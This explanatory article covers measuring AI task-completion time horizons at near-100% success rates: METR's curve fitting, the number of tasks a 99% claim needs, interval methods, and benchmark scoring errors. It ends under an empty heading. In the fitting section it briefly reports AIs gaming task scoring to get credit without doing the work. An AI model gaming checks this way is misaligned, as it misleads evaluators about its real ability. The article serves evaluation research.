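# Measuring AI Task Horizons at Success Rates Near 100%

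## What a time horizon is and how it is read from a success curve

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon, or T50, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, proposed the measure in March 2025. Its widely circulated chart plots T50 against release date. METR also publishes T80, the task length at an 80% success rate, but not T99, the length at 99%, because its data are not adequate to estimate T99.

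A time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, not by how long an AI can work on its own. An AI with a T50 of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes those several times faster than the person would, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR lists its horizon values. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that couldn't simply be split among people working in parallel, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

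The *human time* of a task is how long a skilled person needs for it, either measured by timing people or estimated by an expert. A *run* is one attempt by an AI at one task, scored as success or failure. A *task family* is a group of similar tasks, such as several exercises in converting data files by inferring the rules from examples. Results within a family tend to be similar, since an AI that manages one such conversion will probably manage the next. The *success curve*, p(t), is an AI's success rate on tasks of human time t. The horizon at success rate q, written T_q, is the human time at which p(t) = q. The curve falls as tasks get longer, so a higher q always gives a shorter horizon.

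The success rate at a given length is an average over tasks as well as over runs. GPT-5, for example, has a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at two hours therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the AI can do and tasks it can't.

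### The tasks and their human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's first task suite, which has 170 tasks from three sources. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute HCAST task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 were Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take one to 30 seconds. A typical one is to identify which of four files is a shell script.

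METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks that January and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that an AI could easily get credit for without doing the work. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

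For most tasks, METR measures the human time by paying contractors to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. For the first suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts at 148 tasks, a total of 2,529 hours of work, and estimated the times of 21 more tasks.

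When several people succeeded at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times and leaves out failed attempts. This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. If two people take 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75.

How long a task takes a human depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's human times resemble the contractors'. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer without background in the work.

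### From runs to a fitted curve

METR now runs each AI six independent times on each task; the original study used about eight runs. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers then look for runs in which the AI gamed the scoring, and correct the results. Some tasks yield a graded score, which METR converts to success or failure using a threshold set at human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

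To these results METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, here called the log-logistic curve:

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time of the task. The fit has two unknowns for each AI, h and β. The equation is easier to read when rewritten as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

At t = h the odds of success are even, so h is the T50. The slope β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the human time halves the odds, and a larger β makes them fall faster. Kwa and colleagues took the idea from item response theory, a family of statistical models for exams that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. METR's version uses human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating it from the AIs' results.

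Large task families would dominate the fit if every task counted equally, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen near-identical tasks then has a total weight of four, compared with sixteen if every task counted equally and one if every family did.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the curve many times on data resampled from the original. Each round draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. The original study did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the published interval. Much of the spread comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AIs, so drawing easier tasks raises the horizons of all AIs together. Kwa and colleagues therefore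 trust the trend across models more than any single model's horizon.

The intervals leave out some sources of uncertainty. Every refit assumes the log-logistic shape. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR also treats each human time as exact.

### Two numbers give every horizon

Once METR has h and β, any horizon follows by algebra. Put q in place of p and T_q in place of t:

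q/(1 − q) = (h/T_q)^β

Take both sides to the power 1/β and solve for T_q:

T_q = h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

At q = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and T50 = h. At q = 0.8 it equals 1/4, and at q = 0.99 it equals 1/99:

T80 = h(1/4)^(1/β)

T99 = h(1/99)^(1/β)

For example, GPT-5's published horizons on METR's first suite, collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes for T50 and 25 minutes for T80. Their ratio is 5.48, so β = ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.81. The formula gives the remaining rows of the table.

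| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon, first suite | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | published |
| 80% | 25 minutes | published |
| 90% | 9.2 minutes | computed |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes | computed |
| 98% | 69 seconds | computed |
| 99% | 29 seconds | computed |

The 29 seconds is a consequence of the curve. Nobody obtained it by giving GPT-5 hundreds of half-minute tasks and counting the failures. Eliminating β from the two formulas makes the dependence plain:

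T99 = T50 × (T80/T50)^3.31

The exponent, ln 99 / ln 4, is about 3.3, so it magnifies any error in the ratio of T50 to T80. If GPT-5 had the same T50 but a T80 of 20 minutes, its T99 would be 14 seconds; with a T80 of 30 minutes, it would be 54 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that T80 was four to six times shorter than T50 across their models, which by the formula makes T99 between 99 and about 380 times shorter than T50.

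T80 is a less independent measurement than it seems, as Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't bend separately, and an AI that gets better at tasks it mostly fails can end up with a lower T80. Success on very long tasks flattens the whole curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks even if the AI's record on those tasks hasn't changed. The effect is larger for T99, which is further up the same curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for the higher success rates, but he writes that the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

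The data do not seem to follow the assumed shape closely for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rate between the SWAA items, which all take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks above a minute. GPT-5's computed T99 falls close to that one-minute boundary. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AIs and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

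### Why people want T99, and why METR does not give it

A 50% success rate is useful when the work is easy to check. A programmer can let an AI attempt a fix, run the tests, and discard the attempt if they fail. That rate is less useful when mistakes are serious and hard to spot, because the person has to redo much of the work to check it. According to Kwa's note, some of these tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. By the table above, GPT-5, with a T50 of over two hours, would reach that rate only on tasks of about a minute.

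METR says it stops at 80% because estimating T99 would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on reliably. The estimate would also depend much more on choices of method and on any broken tasks in the suite. Kwa goes further and says that current benchmarks cannot support a 99% fit at all, because it would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time and an error rate far below 1% in the pass or fail results.

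METR expects the true T99 to grow at about the same pace as the lower horizons. Its evidence is that T50 and T80 have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original study. This means that β has shown no strong trend from one generation of AIs to the next. If β stays constant and the log-logistic shape holds up to 99% success, T99 must grow at the same rate. The second condition is doubtful, and T50 and T80 can't test it because both are computed from the same curve. Even if METR is right about the pace, the level of T99 remains unknown.

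### Published values as of late November 2026

METR's January table gives T50 values on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite for seven AIs, with 95% intervals. Three of them show the range near the frontier at the time:

| AI | T50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

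These figures predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its fitting code. In METR's comparison of the two suites, GPT-5's T50 was 2 hours 18 minutes on the first suite, so the new tasks and testing software changed the estimate for the same AI by 55%.

The suite is too easy to measure later AIs precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a T50 of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and their human times are often guesses. An AI that solves nearly every task also has too few failures to show where its success curve falls. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026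 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam reads a T80 of about four hours for Mythos Preview off METR's chart. He compares this with company data on work that researchers actually hand to AIs, where he finds a T80 of only around nine minutes of human time at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports raw success rates for October of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight hours. Some of the gap between METR's chart and the company data depends on whose time is measured, because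 an expert in the field is much faster than METR's contractors. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for that and still finds a gap. Whatever the right correction, a T80 of four hours on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee the same T80 on other work.

In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks chosen to be informative about AI research ability (METR, 2026). Five tasks are far too few to trace a success curve. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that are far longer than those in the earlier suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,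 Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. He adds that most human completion times in the new suite are estimates. The work-week figure is third-hand and has no stated success rate or interval, so it is at best a rough indication.

If it nevertheless stands for a T50 of 40 hours, and T80 is still four to six times shorter, the formula puts T99 between 6 and 24 minutes. The week-long tasks can help METR estimate T50, but METR would need a great many tasks of about ten minutes to learn whether an AI fails only once in a hundred attempts at tasks of that length.

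## How many tasks a 99% claim needs

An evaluator can test a 99% claim without fitting a curve by running the AI on tasks of about the same length and counting the failures. For example, the tasks might all take humans between 8 and 16 minutes. Let p be the AI's success rate over all the tasks of that length that people might give it. Suppose the evaluator draws n of these tasks at random, runs the AI once on each, and sees no failures. How large must n be for this result to support the claim that p is at least 99%?

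### The zero-failure test

An AI with success rate p completes n independent tasks in a row with probability p^n. By the usual convention, the evaluator accepts the claim only if an AI below 99% would have at most a 5% chance of producing the same record. The hardest case is an AI just under 99%, so the condition is

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

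Claiming "99% success with 95% confidence" takes at least 299 tasks, with no failures. The 95% means that an AI with a true success rate below 99% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the tested AI's success rate is above 99%, which also depends on how plausible such a high rate was before the test.

By the same algebra, n trials without a failure give a lower limit on p of 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 1 − 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. The failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty successes support 90%, 300 support 99%, and 3,000 support 99.9%, so each further nine requires ten times as many tasks. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to a program that may fail once in a billion executions, and finds that it needs three billion executions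 without a failure.

The calculation already appears in AI testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same 299 for safety tests meant to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that AI models that revised their output after each error message produced valid code in a systems-engineering language in all 604 cases. The lower limit on the success rate is 99.51%. The formula treats the cases as independent, but each pairs a prompt with one of four models, so cases that share a prompt may well succeed or fail together.

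### Allowing failures, and the chance that a good AI passes

A single failure ends the zero-failure test, even if the task was broken. The evaluator can decide in advance to tolerate up to c failures, at the price of more tasks. The condition is then that an AI at exactly 99% has at most a 5% chance of c or fewer failures:

Σ C(n, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(n−k) ≤ 0.05, summed over k from 0 to c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tasks fail. The table gives the smallest n for each c, and the chance that a better AI passes the resulting test.

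| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if p = 99.5% | Chance of passing if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

An AI that fails one task in 200 on average exceeds the 99% standard, yet it fails the 299-task test, which allows no failures, more than three times out of four. The chance that it passes is called the *power* of the test. Raising the power above 80% for this AI takes about 1,940 tasks, with up to twelve failures allowed. Failing the 299-task test is therefore weak evidence that an AI falls short of 99%, and an evaluator who budgets for exactly 299 tasks is relying on the AI being far better than 99%.

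Kaur's likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a result is under two hypotheses, support the same point. A record of 299 straight successes is only about 4.5 times as probable at a success rate of 99.5% as at 99%. By Kaur's formula, the ratio reaches ten after 458 straight successes.

Lower standards require far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three to show 95% success at 90% confidence.

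The evaluator has to fix the number of allowed failures before testing. Suppose someone plans 299 tasks, sees one failure, and adds 174 more because one failure is acceptable in 473. An AI with a success rate of exactly 99% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### From one band to a time horizon

In his note for METR, Kwa gives a figure of around 300 tasks per band without deriving it. He probably used the zero-failure test, since it requires 299 tasks. If so, 300 is the minimum for an AI that makes no mistakes, and the table above shows how many more tasks an evaluator needs for an AI that makes a few.

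The total number of tasks depends on the number of bands. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings, so bands that each cover one doubling would need 17 × 299 = 5,083 tasks. Bands that each cover a factor of ten would need about 1,500, but a band could then mix one-minute tasks with ten-minute tasks, and its average success rate could reach 99% even if the rate on the longer tasks was below 99%. An evaluator with a rough idea of T99 can skip most of the range. If T99 is almost certainly between 30 seconds and 32 minutes, six doublings cover it, and the total is 1,794 tasks.

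Even if all 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite were in one length band and an AI solved every one, the lower confidence limit on its success rate would be 98.7%. The limit would be at most 95.6% for the 66 very short SWAA tasks in the first suite, and at most 90.8% for the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. Kwa explains in a note that METR put quality before quantity because building tasks and timing people on them was very expensive.

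Passing a band also gives only a lower bound on T99. If success rates fall with length, an AI that passes at 8 to 16 minutes has a T99 of at least about that length. To show that T99 is shorter than some length, the evaluator needs enough failures at that length to rule out a 99% success rate. With 299 tasks, that means seven or more failures, which an AI at exactly 99% would have only about 3% of the time. One to six failures would leave the result undecided, and an AI at exactly 99% would have that many about 92% of the time. Most bands near the true T99 would therefore be undecided, and the evaluator would have to report a range of lengths that might span several bands.

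### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

METR runs each task six times, so fifty tasks in one band would give 300 runs. That would be enough for the zero-failure test only if the runs were independent, and runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If an AI can parse a certain file format, for example, it will probably succeed in all six runs of a task that depends on it, and the last five will add little information about its success rate on other tasks.

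Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 0 if the runs are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of a measured success rate as the sum of two parts. With k tasks and m runs of each, it is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. More runs shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. Since ρ is the share of the total variance that is due to differences between tasks, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), and the total for pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), the sum equals

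p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance of km independent runs. The bracket is the factor by which agreement between runs increases that variance, which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, so 300 runs on 50 tasks are as informative as 75 independent runs. Adding more runs per task soon helps very little, because the equivalent number approaches k/ρ as m grows, which is about 83 for 50 tasks.

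A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, because Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools. The AIs they tested had success rates between 7% and 62%, and ρ could be quite different near 100%. There, ρ will be close to 1 if the remaining failures come from tasks that the AI can never do, and close to 0 if they are random errors, in which case repeated runs will be nearly as good as new tasks.

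For a fixed number of runs, the formula gives the lowest standard error when each run is on a different task. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Repeated runs still help when the question is about the tasks in the suite. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes and other changes to real software. Scores from a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several runs removes much of that noise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only these 500 tasks.

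### Similar tasks and missing tasks

The design effect also applies to task families, where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked how well it works on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template appears many times with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.037.

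The textbook formula underestimated the growth in spread on GSM-Symbolic by 13% to 21% because Qiu's comparison sets used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. With a correction for this, the predictions came within a few percent of the measured values, taking the median over repeated trials. The formula is therefore a sound guide for planning if the evaluator has a reasonable value for ρ.

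The effective number of tasks depends heavily on ρ. Suppose a band has 300 tasks in 30 families of ten. With Qiu's SWE-bench value of ρ, the design effect is 1.33, and the tasks provide as much information as 225 independent ones. With the GSM-Symbolic value, the design effect is 7.66, and the equivalent number is 39. Some HCAST families consist of near-identical exercises, so ρ for METR's tasks is probably well above the SWE-bench value.

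Besides increasing variance, using similar tasks makes a suite more likely to miss a whole kind of task on which the AI fails. Suppose the AI always fails at one kind that makes up 2% of the work in a band, so its true success rate is at most 98%. If the evaluator draws 299 tasks independently, the chance of missing this kind is 0.98^299, or about 0.2%. If the evaluator instead draws 30 families and writes ten tasks for each, the chance is 0.98^30, or about 55%. This is why Kwa asks for *highly diverse* tasks.

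Failures of AI models do concentrate in this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made roughly 100,000 versions of each of several maths word problems and examined where small models went wrong. For three pairs of model and problem, a single value of one parameter accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. For example, when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on its low reasoning setting, solved a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of its failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test without that fraction would have missed most of the failures, however many times it ran the other versions. The concentration grew stronger when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over many runs, which removes random slips and leaves the inputs that the model consistently gets wrong.

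Kim and colleagues worked with narrow problems for which they could list every version. No such list exists for ten-minute software tasks, and some kinds of task have no chance of being included in METR's suite. Kwa notes that the suite has no tasks involving repeated interaction with a person. A larger sample cannot make up for such a gap. The 299 successes support a claim only about the population the tasks came from, and an evaluator who wants to say more needs a reason to think that other work is similar.

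### Intervals when almost every task succeeds

Published success rates often come with an interval based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a nearly normal distribution. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval and p̂ for the observed success rate, the interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If the AI completes every task, p̂ is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap has the same defect, because resampling a record without failures cannot produce a failure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows such zero-width intervals on real language-model tests with 15 and 20 questions.

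METR's published intervals don't collapse like this, because they come from refitting the entire curve. But in a band without failures, their width comes from failures at other task lengths and from the assumed shape of the curve. It doesn't measure how many failures the band might have had with different tasks.

Bowyer and colleagues also measured how often various intervals contain the true success rate. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for AIs whose true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average across all the true rates, and the result is much worse near 100%. For an AI with a true rate of 99% and a test of 299 independent tasks, this interval contains 99% only about 80% of the time. It misses 99% when the AI fails no tasks,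 because it shrinks to exactly 100%, and when the AI fails one, because its lower end is then just above 99%.

Two better intervals are the *Clopper-Pearson* interval, from 1934, and the *Wilson* interval, from 1927. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the values of p compatible with the observed count under the exact binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time, so the zero-failure test is the Clopper-Pearson calculation with zero failures. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the variance at each candidate value of p instead of at p̂. The variance therefore doesn't fall to zero when p̂ is 1, and the lower limit for a record without failures is n/(n + z²).

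A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior distribution over p, which describes how plausible each value was before the test, and updates it on the results. With a uniform prior, s successes and f failures give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution for p. The interval's lower limit is the value that p exceeds with 95% probability. Unlike the other intervals, this one supports a claim about the probability that the AI's success rate is above 99%, given the prior.

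The table compares lower limits for 299 tasks. All the limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% on the lower side (z = 1.645).

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% | 99.12% |
| Bootstrap | 100% | 99.00% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99.00% | 98.42% |
| Wilson | 99.10% | 98.51% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 99.01% | 98.43% |

With one failure in 299 tasks, the normal approximation would still support the 99% claim, although the exact (Clopper-Pearson) calculation requires 473 tasks. The other three methods nearly agree. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals for ordinary use because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. Clopper-Pearson is safer when a result barely meets the 99% threshold. The one-sided Wilson limit reaches 99% after 268 successes with no failures, but an AI with a true success rate of exactly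 99% would do that 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

Software usually reports two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 299 successes in 299 tasks starts at 98.77%, and raising its lower end to 99% takes 368 out of 368. Either convention is valid, but evaluators have to state which one they use.

The prior in a Bayesian interval matters more at 99% than in the middle of the scale. The uniform prior gives only a 1% probability to success rates above 99%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0% and 100%, which raises the lower limit for 299 successes from 99.01% to 99.36%. With that prior, about 190 successes are enough for a 99% claim. Because the choice between these priors changes the number of tasks needed by more than a hundred, an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

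All of these limits assume independent results. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals that were right at every sample size. Their model draws each group's rate from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and it can also treat repeated runs of a task as a group. Suppose an AI does six runs on each of 50 tasks, and the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.6. If its overall rate were exactly 99%, it would have no failures 35% of the time, far above the 5% that the test allows. With no failures, the lower limit is 97.2%, compared with 99.0% for 300 independent successes. The simple design effect, which counts the 300 runs as 75 independent ones, gives 96.1%. The two limits differ because the design effect describes the variance of a score, not the chance of seeing no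 failures.

Resampling whole groups, as METR does with task families, is a common remedy for dependence, but it needs many groups. When Qiu tried it on sets of 100 problems from ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. They contained it 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two software projects, and never with a single project. Qiu suggests taking ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widening the interval accordingly. Near 100% there is little alternative to outside data, because a record with no failures contains no information about whether failures would come in groups. The earlier results would have to come from AIs that failed more often, and their ρ may not hold for an AI that hardly ever fails.

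## Broken tasks, scoring errors and uncertain task lengths

The 299-task test assumes that every recorded failure is a real failure by the AI, that every recorded success is a real success, and that each task takes people about as long as its stated human time. All three assumptions are sometimes wrong. If 2% of the results are wrong, T50 barely changes, but T99 can become impossible to estimate.

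### How wrong results shrink T99

*Label noise* means wrong pass or fail results. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, or a test may reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. Let p be the AI's true success rate, e the rate of wrongly failed runs among those that deserved to pass, and f the rate of wrongly passed runs among those that deserved to fail. Then

observed success = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f

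A run on an impossible task counts towards e if the AI would have solved a working version.

Suppose e is 2% and f is 0. Even a perfect AI, with p = 1, would then score only 98%. Observed success would be below 99% at every task length, so the evaluator would estimate a T99 of zero for every AI. Kwa gives this example in his note for METR. A log-logistic fit would still produce a positive T99 because it assumes that success approaches 100% on short tasks, but the scores would not support that estimate.

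Smaller error rates matter too. With f = 0, the observed success rate is q at the length where the true rate is q/(1 − e). Putting this into the log-logistic curve gives

observed T_q = T_q × (1 − e/(1 − q))^(1/β)

The ratio e/(1 − q) compares the wrongly failed runs with the failures that the horizon allows, which are 50% of runs for T50 but only 1% for T99. With GPT-5's slope of about 0.81, the horizons come out too short by these amounts:

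| Wrongly failed runs (e) | T50 | T80 | T99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 57% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 100% |
| 2% | 5% | 12% | 100% |

The zero-failure test is just as sensitive to e. If e is 0.5%, a perfect AI has only a 22% chance of finishing 299 tasks with no recorded failures.

Wrongly passed runs make horizons too long. They have less influence near 100% success, because they can occur only when the AI fails. With the same slope, the observed T99 is 14% too long if 10% of failed runs are wrongly passed (f = 10%), and it reaches 2.4 times its true value only when f is 50%.

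An evaluator who knew e and f could undo the damage by solving the first formula for p:

p = (observed success − f)/(1 − e − f)

It is difficult to know e precisely enough. If an AI scores 98% and f is 0, its true success rate is 100% if e is 2%, 99.0% if e is 1%, and 98.5% if e is 0.5%. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.5% of tasks have a fault would require checking about 600 randomly chosen tasks and finding no faults.

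### What audits of benchmarks have found

In most benchmarks, far more than 1% of tasks are faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks. AI developers had largely lost interest in such benchmarks once models scored 90% to 95%, because they thought the remaining errors were label noise. The researchers gave each question to several language models and read by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One problem mentions ten cow stalls at the start and twenty later. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and 27 of 300 from SVAMP, which has simpler problems.

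They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. Cleaning eliminated an average of 77% of a model's errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K. The rest were real failures. Even the best model made one mistake on the 274 remaining GSM8K problems. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their mistakes are poor evidence about current AIs. But a 99% claim requires distinguishing a model that failed once in 274 problems from one that failed ten times, and the original scores were too inaccurate for that. Cleaning also removed tasks. None of the fifteen platinum sets has as many as 299 questions, so even a perfect score on one of them would not support 99% success with 95% confidence.

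Coding benchmarks are closer to METR's tasks, and they have remained faulty despite repeated attempts to fix them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount the history of SWE-bench Verified in *Veritas*. When 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

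OpenAI created the verified set but abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that AI models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. That recommendation did not last, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken too. The tasks come from real software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty ones as too strict, too vague or misleading.

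*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much wider survey, in which an AI model inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but it makes many mistakes. On one scientific benchmark, only half of its findings strictly matched other researchers' list of faults, and it missed over a third of the faults listed. Even if half of the flagged coding tasks were sound, though, 7% of coding tasks would be faulty. When Wang and colleagues dropped the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that AIs do on a command line. This suggests that faults cause more wrong failures than wrong passes, although scores would also rise if the model tended to flag tasks that are merely hard.

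These audits count faulty tasks, but a faulty task doesn't always produce a wrong result, since an AI can pass an overly strict test by chance. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 recorded failures of AIs that operate websites and desktop software, and found that 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the 150 cases, the AI had done the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. For example, one task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate varied by benchmark. On one, 5 of 23 failures were wrong, and on another, none of 24 were.

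The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, not an estimate of e, and it would be much higher for a better AI. Suppose e is 2% and f is 0. About 2% of the recorded failures are then wrong for an AI with a true success rate of 50%, compared with about two thirds for an AI with a true success rate of 99%. Near 100%, recorded failures should therefore come from faults in the benchmark at least as often as from faults of the AI, unless the tasks have exceptionally few faults.

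### What repeated checking can and cannot remove

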